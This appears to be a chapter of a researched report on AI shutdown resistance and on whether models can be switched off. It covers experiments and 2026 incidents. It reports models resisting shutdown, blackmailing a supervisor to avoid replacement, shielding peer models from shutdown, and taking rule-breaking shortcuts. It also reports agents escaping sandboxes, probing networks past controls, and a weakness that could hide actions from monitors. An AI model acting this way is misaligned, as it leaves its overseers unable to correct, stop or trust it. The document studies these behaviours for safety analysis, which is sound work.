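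### Survival or an unfinished task?

Rajamanoharan and Nanda, who study the inner workings of models at Google DeepMind, ran a similar test in 2025 to find out why the models behaved this way. Their *Self-preservation or Instruction Ambiguity?* reports 1,000 runs of Gemini 2.5 Pro in each of five conditions. The model had to submit all its answers at the end, so a shutdown partway through would make it fail the whole task. The scoring was stricter than Palisade's because anything other than immediately fetching the next problem counted as non-compliance, even trying to submit the answers early.

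| What the researchers told Gemini 2.5 Pro | Runs in which it complied at once |
|---|---|
| Nothing in advance about a shutdown | 7% |
| A shutdown message may come, and it must comply | 84% |
| Complying takes precedence over every other instruction, and how to comply | 100% |
| The same, and a newer model will replace it after the machine is wiped | 100% |
| Nothing in advance, but the shutdown comes after it has submitted its answers | 100% |

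OpenAI's o3 and o4-mini also complied every time in the last three conditions, over 500 runs each. Even with no failures in 1,000 runs, the true failure rate could be as high as about 0.3%. The DeepMind researchers say resistance might reappear with more runs or in a modified environment.

When Gemini failed to comply, it wrote in its reasoning that it had to complete its task or at least save its progress. Its reasoning also raised the possibility that the shutdown message was part of the challenge in 33% of the non-compliant runs in the first condition, and in 89% of the much smaller number in the second. In the discussion below the post, one of the researchers compared this to an escape room, where a player who is told that picking up the key will end the game may think the announcement is part of the puzzle. A reader had offered a less forgiving comparison, saying that if you tell someone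 to take a maths quiz, and to let go of their pen if anybody comes to take it, you don't expect them to hide the pen.

Palisade had meanwhile tested its own clearer instructions. Futurism's *Go Out Swinging* quotes Palisade's finding that removing the ambiguity lowered resistance but "often does not eliminate it". Google DeepMind tried Palisade's wording in its own environment and confirmed that it worked less well. Palisade replied that it had never claimed the models had a survival drive, and that it too attributed much of the behaviour to something like a drive to complete the task. The two groups largely agree about the cause but disagree about how reassuring it is that some wording works, since anyone who tries enough prompts can probably find one that removes a given behaviour.

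Separating the two motives requires a situation in which they lead to different behaviour. A model that cares only about its task should accept a shutdown once the task is done, and all three of DeepMind's models did. A model that values its own survival should resist more when somebody threatens to wipe it. DeepMind's models didn't, but the researchers made the threat only alongside the instruction that had already produced perfect compliance, and that instruction could have outweighed a mild preference for survival. Adding the threat to the weaker instruction, where compliance was 84%, would have left room for such a preference to show.

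Another approach is to keep the task the same and change the model's role in it. *Existential Indifference* describes a benchmark by Migliarini and colleagues (2026) in which a model decides whether a company should replace one AI system with another. The model is sometimes cast as the current system and sometimes as the proposed replacement. If it invents switching costs in the first role and dismisses the same costs in the second, the task cannot explain the difference. Experimenters could also train a goal into a model instead of stating it in the prompt, which one of the DeepMind researchers expected to produce stronger resistance.

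The older theory never depended on a drive to survive, as Omohundro's chess robot shows. A reader of the DeepMind post argued on these grounds that the models had followed the reasoning that theorists worry about, and that explicit instructions had merely outweighed it. The researcher replied that how easily people can control a model depends on where its goal comes from. If the goal comes from the prompt, the operator can also use the prompt to give shutdown priority, but a goal that the model carries from one context to the next might persist however the prompt is worded. He called the first kind of model a powerful and dangerous tool, and the second a dangerous agent in its own right. Palisade's test provides good evidence of such tools and very little of such agents. An operator who omits the right instruction may still find the model hard to stop.

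### Blackmail in a simulated office

In Palisade's test, shutdown would only have stopped the models from finishing some maths problems. In 2025, Aengus Lynch and colleagues at Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, published a study in which models faced replacement and had a harmful way to avoid it. They tested 16 models from several developers (Nolan, 2025, *Leading AI models show up to 96% blackmail rate*). In the best-known scenario, the model worked inside a fictional company and had access to the company's email. It learned that a supervisor was about to replace it and was having an affair. The researchers recorded how often the model threatened to reveal the affair unless the supervisor called off the replacement.

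Claude Opus 4 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash did so in 96% of runs, OpenAI's GPT-4.1 and xAI's Grok 3 Beta in 80%, and DeepSeek-R1 in 79%. The figure for Claude Opus 4 comes from a text-only version of the test, according to The Decoder.

The usual criticism is that the scenario was contrived, and Anthropic conceded much of this itself. Its researchers wrote that they had "forced models into binary choices between failure and harm", while a real workplace would usually offer something in between, such as raising an objection with a colleague. They called a separate scenario, in which most of the models were willing to let a fictional executive die, "extremely contrived". The criticism is right that a 96% rate in a situation built to leave two options is almost no evidence of how often blackmail would occur in an office. But it doesn't explain why the models chose blackmail when they could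 have accepted replacement.

Task completion does not obviously explain the resistance either, because models in Anthropic's study seemed to resist even when they had no specific goal to protect, as a reader of the DeepMind post pointed out. *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn et al., 2026) suggests that the model treated the prompt as the opening of a dramatic story and continued it as a fictional AI would. On this explanation, the model had learned how to behave as Claude in a chat window but not as an email agent in a crisis, because almost all its safety training had consisted of chats without tools. In a related test about sabotaging research, Claude Sonnet 4 misbehaved more often when the AI in the scenario had a name other than Claude. In another experiment, extra training on documents about how Claude should behave, together with fictional stories about well-behaved AIs, cut the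 blackmail rate from 65% to 19%.

Anthropic changed that training. Its *Teaching Claude why* reports that no Claude model since Haiku 4.5 has resorted to blackmail in the test. Anthropic measured this on its own models, but the change is large, and the training experiments make it fairly clear that training caused it.

### Tests on the models of 2026

The models in both 2025 studies are now old. *ShutdownMod* (2026), by Biyani, Luyasu and colleagues including Thornley, is the most extensive test of recent ones. The researchers took recordings of agents at work, inserted a request to stop, and asked a model to respond to the recording up to that point. The recordings came from SWE-bench Verified, where agents fix bugs in software projects; Terminal-Bench 2, where they work by typing commands; and SWE-chat, a collection of real conversations between developers and coding agents. The researchers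 tested seven models on 50 recordings from each source, with six kinds of request and ten possible points of interruption, for a total of 63,000 evaluations.

An agent has good reason to doubt a message telling it to stop, because the message may be a prompt injection, an instruction that an outsider has hidden in the material the agent reads. Biyani and colleagues therefore gave the models a tool for checking whether a request carried the operator's digital signature. With the tool, models failed to comply in 0.8% of cases on SWE-bench, 3.6% on Terminal-Bench and 1.4% on SWE-chat. In earlier runs without the tool, the combined rate on the first two benchmarks was 12%, based on 300 responses per model on each. The researchers also planted 32 fake stop requests per model in Terminal-Bench data, to which the right response was to keep working.

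| Model (Terminal-Bench 2) | Did not stop; could check the request | Did not stop; could not check it | Stopped for a fake request |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3.8 27B | 11.7% | 47.5% | 0 of 32 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 8.5% | 6.7% | 5 of 32 |
| Kimi K3 | 3.9% | 29.1% | 5 of 32 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 1.1% | 4.0% | 26 of 32 |
| Grok 4.6 | 0.4% | 7.3% | 15 of 32 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0.3% | 3.7% | 12 of 32 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 0.0% | 23.0% | 1 of 32 |

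Fable 5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro differ most clearly in the last two columns. Fable 5 rarely obeyed a fake request, but when it had no way to check requests, it also ignored nearly a quarter of the genuine ones. Gemini stopped for almost anyone, including strangers. An agent that obeys every stop request can be switched off by anyone who can get text in front of it, so perfect obedience is the wrong goal. A signature check helps a good deal, but only if the agent uses it, and many of the responses that called a request suspicious came from agents that hadn't run the check.

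Biyani and colleagues also sorted the reasons models gave for carrying on. On Terminal-Bench, the most common was that the request seemed suspicious (39% of non-compliant responses), followed by the importance of the task (22%). Some models treated a budget warning as a reason to work faster. On SWE-chat, 61% of the non-compliant responses came after the model had confirmed that the request was genuine. That figure overstates the resistance, because nearly a fifth of the non-compliant responses there agreed to stop but selected the option to postpone. None of the named categories concerns the model's own survival, but a catch-all category covers 8% to 17% of responses, and a stated reason may not be the real one.

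In all three settings, models complied most when the request said that the team had cancelled the task. That is what one would expect of models that care about the task, but it doesn't rule out a concern for survival, because the cancellation message, unlike most of the others, didn't mention terminating anything.

This test measures milder behavior than Palisade's did. Biyani and colleagues counted a model as non-compliant if it postponed, refused or simply went on with its work, which most non-compliant models on the two benchmarks did. On those benchmarks, the researchers recorded the model's response without running its commands. An operator who gets such a response can still end the process from outside, so a polite refusal is a much smaller obstacle to shutdown than interference with the switch.

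In *Instrumental Choices*, Wiedermann-Möller, Dung and Andriushchenko (2026) come closer to measuring interference. They gave ten models seven ordinary office and computing tasks, each with an approved procedure and a shortcut that would usually break the rules. In some tasks, the shortcut involved controls that would shut down a machine or a training run. Across all seven tasks, the models took a shortcut in 86 of 1,680 runs (5.1%). Two Gemini models accounted for two thirds of these cases, and the other eight models took shortcuts in about 2% of their runs. Blocking the approved procedure, which left the models no permitted way to finish, raised the rate by 15.7 percentage points. Telling them that success was critical had no comparable effect.

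Resistance was far more common in two less ordinary settings. Palisade Research's *Shutdown Resistance in Large Language Models, on robots!* describes a language model that steered a robot dog around a room containing a large red shutdown button. After seeing a person press the button, the model acted to prevent the shutdown in 3 of 10 trials with the physical robot and 52 of 100 in simulation. Ten trials are too few for a useful estimate, since 3 out of 10 is consistent with a true rate anywhere from roughly 10% to 60%. Explicit instructions to allow shutdown reduced the behaviour but did not eliminate it in simulation.

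The other setting involved a second AI. *Peer-Preservation in Frontier Models*, presented at the 2026 International Conference on Machine Learning, tested eight models that had information about their past dealings with another model. All eight sometimes acted to keep that model from being shut down, at rates of up to 99%, although nobody had asked them to protect it. They did this more often for a cooperative model, but also for an uncooperative one. They also protected themselves more when another model was present. An assigned task doesn't easily explain this behavior. Fortune (2026) reports that the researchers considered several explanations, including a general aversion to harming other agents and patterns learned from human writing about protecting others. The result suggests that a model assigned to supervise another may not reliably switch it off.

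### What a perfect score is worth

The eight models included Claude Haiku 4.5 and Claude Opus 4.5, which never blackmail anyone in Anthropic's test. A perfect score on one test of self-preservation therefore doesn't guarantee good behaviour on another.

Part of the reason may be how the models were trained. Kutasov and colleagues say that Anthropic trained two released models, Sonnet 4.5 and Haiku 4.5, on scenarios resembling the blackmail test. They found that such training lowers the measured rate of blackmail without reducing misbehaviour on other tests, which makes the underlying problem harder to detect. Later Claude models had no such training, so their perfect scores are better evidence. That evidence is still limited, because the blackmail scenario has been public since 2025 and newer models may have been trained on text about it.

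Models may also behave well because they recognise that they are being tested. *Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026* (Lynch, Hughes and colleagues, 2026) reports that Sonnet 4.5's blackmail rate rose from 0% to about 7% when researchers suppressed its internal representations of being in an evaluation. Claude Opus 4's rate was 96%, so most of the improvement did not depend on recognising the test, but some of it apparently did.

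Test awareness is a growing problem. Anthropic's system card (the report a developer publishes with a new model) for Claude Mythos 5 describes the model's rates of test awareness as "significant, and not always verbalized", so reading its reasoning won't catch every case. The card for Claude Sonnet 5 reports significantly more openly stated awareness than in earlier models. Recognising a test can also increase bad behaviour, as when Gemini 2.5 Pro took the shutdown message for a puzzle, so experimenters can't assume that models misbehave more outside tests than in them.

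AI judges used by Biyani and colleagues found that tests built from real conversations in SWE-chat were significantly harder to recognise as tests than those built from benchmarks. Gemini 3.1 Pro, Grok 4.6, GPT-5.6 Sol and Fable 5 never failed to comply in 3,000 SWE-chat evaluations each. The judges were not the models under test, which may notice different clues. Still, this is some of the best evidence that the leading models now stop when an operator clearly and verifiably asks them to.

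Measured resistance to clear shutdown requests has probably fallen since 2025, at least in the models tested. Grok 4 resisted in 72% of Palisade's runs despite an instruction to allow shutdown, whereas its successor Grok 4.6 failed to stop in fewer than 1% of cases where it could check the request. The two tests differ too much for an exact comparison. As models get better at recognising tests, researchers will also find it harder to tell whether a low rate holds outside them.

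### Would a model resist in a catastrophe?

Thorstad criticises an argument that experiments like these support. It says that some current systems resist shutdown in some situations, that without substantial intervention some future systems will probably do the same, and that some of those future systems will therefore probably resist even when their actions would lead to an existential catastrophe. He expects little disagreement about the first two steps, but gives four reasons why Palisade's study, which he regards as the most comprehensive available, does not support the third.

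His first reason is that the models' task involved no catastrophe or other significant harm. This is a strong point, because a model that keeps doing maths after a shutdown notice has not shown that it would keep going if people would die as a result. Anthropic's scenarios did involve serious harm, but it was fictional, and the models may have known that. Reassuring results are limited in the same way, because a model that stops work on a software bug when asked is also weak evidence of how models would behave in a catastrophe.

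Thorstad also objects that Palisade's evidence comes from a single study of a single task. Later work has largely answered this objection, since Biyani and colleagues alone used 150 recordings and six kinds of request. The wider evidence mostly supports his conclusion, because resistance was rare in ordinary work. But rates varied greatly with the setting, so a low rate in one kind of task is a poor guide to the rate in another.

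The third reason, that the problem lay largely with Grok 4, is the weakest. It is true of the runs in which Palisade told the models to allow a shutdown, but without that instruction, o3 and GPT-5 resisted about as often as Grok 4. The problem also hasn't been limited to one model or developer. Qwen 3.8 27B did worst in Biyani and colleagues' main test, and two Gemini models did worst in *Instrumental Choices*, while Grok 4.6 was among the most compliant. A developer can't rule out resistance in its next model just because its current one behaves well. And one widely used model could be enough to cause a catastrophe.

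Finally, Thorstad cites DeepMind's finding that clearer instructions eliminated the resistance. The experiments support him, and the remedy is simple: an operator can state in advance that shutdown comes first and give the agent a way to verify the request. But DeepMind's researchers wrote their successful instructions after reading how the model had misunderstood the earlier ones, and they did not claim that the wording would work elsewhere. An operator would have to get the wording right before an emergency, for a situation that nobody had tested. Thorstad concludes that developers should work on making shutdown requests clear and well explained, especially where a catastrophe is possible.

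## Can a model that runs on many servers be switched off?

Most experiments on shutdown resistance involve a single instance, but a popular hosted model runs as thousands of instances. *If Anyone Builds It* warns that it is hard to "just unplug a datacenter". Physically unplugging one is hard, but a company can withdraw a model from users without doing so, as Anthropic did worldwide in a single evening in June 2026.

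### From one file to many machines

The developer of a hosted model copies its weights file to every data centre that will run the model. Servers there then load the weights into their chips' memory. A leading model is too big for one chip, so each instance runs across several chips, often the eight in a single server. Each instance answers many users at once.

A user's request goes first to a gateway, a program that checks the user's account, identifies the requested model, and forwards the request to an instance with spare capacity. The service feeds the whole conversation to the model again with each new message, so two messages in the same chat can go to different machines, even in different buildings. If a server fails, the gateway stops sending it work and other software starts a new instance from the stored weights, which the user may notice as a short delay.

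Developers also sell their models through other companies. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) lists Amazon Web Services, Google Cloud and Microsoft Foundry as sales channels alongside Anthropic's own platform, and each cloud company runs its own gateways. Some customers, especially governments, may want a copy on machines they control, perhaps on a network with no connection to the internet. Such a copy doesn't depend on the developer's gateway, so the developer needs the customer's cooperation to withdraw it.

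Cutting the power to one server, or even to a whole data centre, therefore achieves little. But the gateways that make the service resilient also make it easy to withdraw, because every request has to pass through one. If the developer removes the model from the list of available models, every later request for it fails, even if instances are still running behind the gateway. Staff can then unload the weights and use the chips for other work.

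### How many servers?

Available estimates suggest that a popular model runs on far fewer than the "millions of servers" people sometimes claim. Josh You, an analyst at the research organisation Epoch AI, put OpenAI's total at around 500,000 GPUs (the chips that run most models) at the start of 2025, according to Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?* The article also cites an estimate that 44% of the company's compute went to inference (running finished models to produce answers). At eight GPUs per server, that is about 62,500 servers in total, with about 27,500 used for inference across all the models OpenAI offered.

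OpenAI has added chips since then, but to fill two million such servers it would have had to reach 16 million chips, 32 times You's estimate, in under two years. Even fivefold growth a year, which You called ambitious, would have multiplied the total by only about 17 by October 2026. One company more likely has tens or hundreds of thousands of servers, and a single model uses only some of them.

The machines are also concentrated. By early 2025 the largest AI data centres each held 100,000 chips or more, so five of that size could have housed all the chips in You's estimate. OpenAI's chips were spread more widely, but they were still in large buildings, and the operators knew where the chips were.

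Training is even more concentrated and easier to stop. According to Transformer, the next big step up in scale would have occupied about half of OpenAI's chips for three months. Chips training one model have to exchange results constantly, so if some stop, the rest soon have to wait. The training program saves the weights at intervals, so a company can pause a run and resume it later without losing much of the work.

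### The Fable 5 suspension

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 on 9 June 2026. Both use the same underlying model. Fable 5 had strong safeguards and went on general sale, while Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards and went only to trusted partners in Project Glasswing, Anthropic's programme for defensive cybersecurity.

Two days later Andy Jassy, Amazon's chief executive, told senior US officials that Amazon researchers had got the model to give out restricted information about cyberattacks. *How a warning from Amazon led the White House to shut down* (Nolan, 2026) uses several news reports to reconstruct what happened next. Officials spent hours on the phone with Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, who argued that the method bypassed the safeguards only narrowly. David Sacks, a White House adviser, later said the administration had asked Amodei to fix the problem or withdraw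 the model, and that he had refused. On Friday 12 June the government barred Anthropic from giving any foreign national access to either model. Bloomberg's *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order* (2026) reports that a US official confirmed the order came from the Commerce Department.

Although the order did not require cutting off Americans, Anthropic disabled both models for everyone, because the order took effect immediately and the company had no reliable way to check a user's nationality in real time. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026) records when the order arrived. The programmer Simon Willison (2026) recorded when he lost access, using a script that sent Fable 5 a greeting about once a minute. Amazon's status notice gives a third time. IsDown's *Fable 5 and Mythos 5 Access* (2026) reproduces the notice's text, and Pingoru's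 *Amazon Bedrock — N. Virginia* (2026) gives the time zone.

| 12 June, US Eastern time | Event |
|---|---|
| 5:21 pm | Anthropic receives the order |
| 9:01 pm | Willison can still use Fable 5 |
| 9:26 pm | Amazon announces that Anthropic has asked it to revoke access "for all users in all regions" |
| 9:57 pm | Fable 5 answers Willison's script |
| 9:59 pm | Anthropic's service refuses the script and recommends Claude Opus 4.8 |

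Willison lost access 4 hours and 38 minutes after the order. His log covers only one account, and others may have lost access earlier or later. But the technical step seems to have been quick, since the last answer and the first refusal in his log were only a minute apart. Anthropic probably spent the rest of the time reading the order, deciding how to comply and telling the cloud companies. A source familiar with Anthropic told Nolan that the company had 90 minutes to pull the model, though it is unclear when those 90 minutes began.

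Anthropic complied but objected publicly. It said that the order gave no specific details of the danger, and that finding a narrow bypass was no reason to recall a model "deployed to hundreds of millions of people". *Redeploying Fable 5* describes later tests that support its case. Several weaker models found the same software flaws as Fable 5, and every model Anthropic tried, including the much smaller Haiku 4.5, could produce the one demonstration of an attack. Anthropic was testing its own product, but if the results are right, the government removed one model while others with the ability it was worried about stayed on sale.

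The shutdown is strong evidence that a model running on many servers can be switched off, whichever side was right about the danger. The people who raised the alarm, gave the order and carried it out worked for different organisations, and the developer thought the order was a mistake, but the model still went offline the same evening. For users abroad, this meant the model could be switched off from another country. According to Nolan, the former French prime minister Édouard Philippe remarked that others can unplug the infrastructure they control.

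### Which copies kept running?

The Next Web's *Early users of Anthropic’s Mythos still have access after US order* reports that Anthropic had given roughly 200 organisations access to Mythos Preview, a forerunner of Mythos 5, and that some of them kept it after the order. According to Heise's *Anthropic's AI Mythos*, Cisco and the security firm Dragos confirmed that they had kept access, while other Glasswing participants, including the EU's cybersecurity agency, lost it. National Technology News' *Anthropic leaves select firms with Mythos access* notes that the order did not explicitly mention Mythos Preview.

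The result was uneven even within the US government. Two people familiar with the matter told Defense One that some analysts at the National Security Agency had lost access to Mythos 5 (*Parts of NSA lose Mythos 5 access after White House imposes limits*, 2026). One of them said the agency might still be able to use earlier versions under prior arrangements. It isn't clear whose machines those versions ran on.

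None of these reports describes a copy that Anthropic wanted to stop and couldn't. The exceptions seem to have come from the wording of the order and from earlier agreements. That is reassuring about Anthropic's ability to stop copies, but it also means that an official ordering a company to switch off "the model" has to know which versions exist and who has them.

The suspended model was almost certainly still running somewhere. During the suspension Anthropic trained a new filter to block the method Amazon had found, and testers at the Commerce Department tried both the old and new safeguards. The weights were intact throughout. The government allowed some US organisations to use Mythos 5 again on 26 June and lifted the controls on 30 June, 18 days after imposing them. Anthropic put Fable 5 back on sale the next day. In the terms used earlier, the suspension cut off access, and it was fully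 reversible.

### OpenAI's pauses

The Fable 5 order removed a finished product. OpenAI also stopped several kinds of internal work in 2026, after models got around its restrictions or, in July, attacked the AI company Hugging Face. Most of the details are in OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) and *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), and in Business Standard's *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs*.

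| Pause | What OpenAI stopped | What it left running | How it ended |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before July | Internal use of one model built to work alone for very long periods | Other models | Limited internal access returned several weeks before OpenAI disclosed the pause on 20 July |
| July and August | First, research runs in which frontier models could execute code or use tools with internet access; later, two weeks of training on its latest models meant for release | Smaller training runs and evaluations | Over by 18 August, though the largest planned run and many jobs involving the Astra model were still on hold |
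| September | One training run for good, then all other training, evaluation and tool use for its most capable models | Less capable models, and use without tools | Training and internal use resumed on 1 October |

The training in the second and third rows was reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts tasks and the training program strengthens whatever behavior earned a high score. Many of those tasks involve tools, so the model acts as an agent while it learns. Halting this training therefore stops agents that are already running as well as the development of a future model. But stopping the agents doesn't retract what they have already released. The long-horizon model had posted its work to a public website against instructions. OpenAI quickly closed the post, but other people had already copied the method.

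In August OpenAI said it aimed for its monitoring system to raise an alert within 30 minutes of detecting worrying activity. For the most serious alerts, staff then had another 30 minutes to establish that it was a false alarm, and if they couldn't, they were expected to pause the activity. This puts the burden of proof on whoever wants to keep the system running, which is appropriate in an emergency. OpenAI also said the monitoring used roughly 20% as much compute as the activity it monitored.

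The rule did not work as intended a month later. On 20 September an agent in a training run found a gap in OpenAI's network controls and used it to question an outside chatbot. The run should have stopped automatically but didn't, and staff were confused about whether it should have. Someone stopped it by hand about two and a half hours after a human reviewer had acknowledged the alert, which was five times the 30 minutes allowed for checking one. The delay happened even though OpenAI controlled every machine involved. It seems to have done little damage, since the agent was asking the chatbot for trivia and for ways to reach the web, but a system doing something worse would have had just as long to do it.

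OpenAI then widened the pause. Condon (2026), in *OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed US government sites*, reported that the company would resume only once it was confident that it had additional safeguards, and that it expected to "hit pause" again as AI develops. OpenAI restarted reinforcement learning and internal use of its frontier models on 1 October, according to The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*. The 11 days in that title seem to be counted from the stopped run on 20 September. Condon dates the decision to stop everything else to Friday 25 September, which would make the wider pause about six days long.

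OpenAI spent part of that time having teams of agents try to break out of its own research systems. The agents escaped from their sandboxes (sealed-off environments for running untrusted code), moved between systems and reached the live internet through previously unknown flaws. OpenAI says it fixed the flaws and found no easy route out that would also have hidden the agents from its monitors. The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) also reports that METR and Redwood Research, two organisations that evaluate AI safety, had reviewed OpenAI earlier in the year and found a weakness that agents could have used to keep hundreds of their actions from being monitored. OpenAI told them it had patched every vulnerability affecting its production safeguards, but they had not verified the fixes.

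### Retired models stay in storage

Companies also take models out of service for ordinary reasons. Anthropic's *Model deprecations* explains that the company retires old models to free capacity for new ones. Anthropic has committed to preserving the weights of every publicly released model, and of every model it deploys for significant internal use after making the commitment, for at least as long as the company exists. It wants to be able to make past models available again. Claude Opus 3, retired on 5 January 2026, was the first model to go through Anthropic's full retirement process. Anthropic's *An update on our model deprecation commitments for Claude Opus 3* lists risks to safety and to the models' welfare among the drawbacks of retiring models.

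In *Anthropic Commits To Model Weight Preservation*, the blogger thezvi praised the commitment as going beyond anything he had seen at other AI companies. Other companies may keep old weights without having promised to. Storing a file costs very little compared with training a model, and OpenAI kept even the internal prototype involved in the Hugging Face attack. In an update on 28 July, OpenAI (2026) said that it had "deactivated, encrypted, and restricted" the prototype from research access, and did not mention deleting it.

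For most purposes a stored model is as safe as a deleted one. Keeping the weights may even make a model easier to retire. If Bostrom is right that an agent loses less when its copies survive, a model that expects its developer to keep its weights has less reason to resist. But a stored file can be stolen, or later managers with different views about the danger can reload it.

### Unwilling owners and escaped copies

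If Anyone Builds It gives two reasons why control of the data centres might not be enough. First, companies are reluctant to switch off anything that earns them money. The book argues that when companies have caught models planning to steal their own weights, they have explained the incidents away by saying that the model was too incompetent to succeed or that the test was contrived. Second, in a version of the treacherous turn, a smarter AI could leave before anyone notices. By then it might be running in a rogue state's data centre, or as smaller copies on stolen computers.

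OpenAI's pauses count against the first argument, at least in its strongest form. The company did stop work in response to warning signs, and it said that meeting its new security standards had brought "great cost and delays to frontier research". But as far as its announcements show, it stopped only its own research and internal use, and never took a product away from paying customers. Only one product was taken off sale in these cases, and its developer withdrew it because a government ordered it to, over the developer's objections. The events of 2026 therefore show that a developer will delay its next model and that a government can make it withdraw a current one, but they provide much less evidence about whether a developer would voluntarily give up its main source of income.

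The second argument remains untested. None of these accounts describes a model trying to prevent its own suspension, and Business Standard's account doesn't attribute the failed automatic stop in September to the model. An owner can switch off a hosted model within hours, however many servers it runs on, as long as the model stays where the owner put it. But closing a gateway doesn't stop copies that other people run on their own machines, whether they stole the file or the developer gave it to them.

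## What can be switched off once a model's weights are public?

Anthropic could withdraw Fable 5 in an evening because its customers only had a connection to the model. Someone who downloads an open-weight model has the model itself, as a set of ordinary files. One user's copy of Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3*, among the largest open models, consists of 96 parts of about 17 GB each, or roughly 1.6 terabytes in total, and fits on a 2-terabyte drive. The user can load the files onto suitable hardware, disconnect it from the internet and keep using the model, because running it does not require contact with the developer.

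A developer who regrets a release can delete the original page, which stops new downloads from there but doesn't affect the copies people already have. Changing the licence achieves even less. New terms give the developer at most a legal claim against operators it can identify, and people who downloaded the model earlier will usually cite the old terms.

The developer of a closed model has several ways to limit misuse, according to *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* (2026) by Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models. The developer can detect and disrupt misuse, improve safeguards when someone finds a hole in them, control who has access, and withdraw the model. After an open release, AISI wrote, "these options are lost permanently".

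Copies of a published model can spread quickly. The Chinese company Z.ai published the weights of GLM-5.3 on 28 August 2026. By 6 September, its model page on the hosting site Hugging Face, *GLM-5.3* (2026), showed 410,074 downloads in the past month and linked to 37 compressed versions and 3 versions with further training. Downloads outnumber operators, since one company may download the same files many times. But even if only one download in a hundred gave a new operator a complete copy, there would be about 4,100 copies after nine days.

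People also republish the weights they download. Copies of Xiaomi's *MiMo-V2.5-Pro* (2026) are available on a separate hosting platform and under another user's account on Hugging Face, where the copy had 18 downloads in a month. Both would stay up if Xiaomi deleted its own page. A search would find those two copies but not one on a private disk, and some researchers fear that a model could put a copy there itself.

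### The LLaMA leak

Meta found out in 2023 how hard it is to get a file back. On 24 February it announced LLaMA, a family of four language models with 7 billion to 65 billion parameters (the learned numbers that make up the weights). Meta did not intend to publish the weights. Researchers at universities, public bodies and companies could apply for a copy under a noncommercial licence, and Meta would decide case by case. It said these limits would "maintain integrity and prevent misuse".

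About a week later, a user of the message board 4chan posted a BitTorrent link to the whole package, according to *Runaway LLaMA*, an article in the newsletter The Batch. BitTorrent users send pieces of a file directly to each other, so there is no central server to shut down. Other users soon put copies on GitHub and Hugging Face. By 4 March, one of these users had the smallest model running in about 22 GB of graphics memory, according to gHacks' *Brace for impact*. A good gaming card of the time had 24 GB.

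Futurism's *Loose Lips* cites Clement Delangue, the head of Hugging Face, as saying that Meta filed takedown requests. Such requests can work against a company with a public website and a legal department, but they are of little use against anonymous people exchanging pieces of a file. On 6 June, Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal wrote to Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, about the leak. *Hawley and Blumenthal Demand Answers from Meta, Warn of Misuse* (2023), from Hawley's office, quotes their complaint that the model had become "available to anyone, anywhere in the world, without monitoring or oversight".

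Of the four conditions for a shutdown, only reach failed here. Meta learned of the leak within days and was willing to act, and the model did not interfere. Vetting applicants did not prevent the leak, because each approved applicant received the complete file and it took only one to pass it on. The consequences were limited mainly because LLaMA could do little that was dangerous, but the models anyone can download today are far more capable.

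### The open models of late 2026

| Model | Developer | Weights published | Parameters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi K3 | Moonshot AI, Beijing | 27 July 2026 | 2.8 trillion |
| GLM-5.3 | Z.ai, China | 28 August 2026 | 753 billion |
| Mistral Large 4 | Mistral, Paris | 29 October 2026 | About 1 trillion |

The date for Kimi K3 comes from Lv (2026), in *Moonshot AI Says Kimi K3 Is World's First Open-Source 3T-Class Model*, and the date for GLM-5.3 from Cornelißen (2026), in *GLM-5.3*. Mistral had promised its weights by the end of October and released them two days before that deadline, as Stanciuc (2026) confirms in *Mistral releases open weights for its 1 trillion-parameter Large 4 model*. Mistral calls Large 4 the best open model for coding. Its model card ranks Chinese open models higher on a broader index of ability, according to news.at's *Mistral Large 4*. Xiaomi's MiMo-V2.6-Pro is another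 strong competitor, scoring 56% in Mistral's own comparison on a test of finding and repairing security flaws, against 51% for Mistral Large 4.

Z.ai announced GLM-5.3 on 14 August but held back the weights for two weeks. The model had become so good at finding and exploiting security flaws that the company wanted to strengthen its safeguards first, and meanwhile only selected security partners could use it. The delay was Z.ai's last chance to make a decision that covered every copy. Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026) reports that the company acknowledged it would be unable to control how people modified or used the model after release.

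Eleven weeks after the US government forced Fable 5 offline, anyone could download Z.ai's GLM-5.3, which was slightly better at finding known software flaws, scoring 84.5% to Fable 5's 83.8% on the CyberGym benchmark. GLM-5.3 was much weaker at turning flaws into working attacks. Given six hours per task, it solved 130 of the 869 tasks on the ExploitGym benchmark, compared with 247 for Fable 5. Z.ai produced these figures itself, but some show its own model doing worse, which makes them somewhat easier to believe.

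### How far behind are open models?

If a government has a hosted model withdrawn, the public loses access to its abilities only until an open model catches up. Epoch AI estimated in May 2026 that this takes about four months, based on an index that combines many benchmarks. Since January, the best open models had trailed the best closed ones on that index by an average of 8 points, similar to the gap between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5.

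In July 2026, AISI measured a lag of four to seven months in cyberattack skills. The lower figure comes from 70 short tasks, such as finding a weakness in a program, on which GLM-5.2 performed about as well as the best models released four months earlier. The higher figure comes from simulated attacks on whole networks. One has 32 steps and would take a human expert an estimated 20 hours. On average, GLM-5.2 got as far in it as Claude Opus 4.5, which is nearly seven months older. AISI considers the network results weaker evidence because it has fewer of them.

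Other measurements are similar. CAISI, the US government's centre for testing AI models, found that GLM-5.2 performed about as well overall as a model released six months earlier, and about as well in cyber skills as one released four months earlier. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* gives a lag of six to seven months in cyber skills as of October 2026, with GLM-5.3 as the best open model.

It is hard to tell whether open models are catching up with closed ones. AISI found that the gap in cyber skills had narrowed since 2025, when it was six to ten months, but Epoch AI's estimate of the overall gap rose from about three months in October 2025 to four in May 2026. Developers can also tune their models to well-known benchmarks, which makes the gap look smaller than it is. AISI warns that its result does not predict whether open models will match the unusually large jump in cyber skills that two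 closed models, Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5, made in April 2026.

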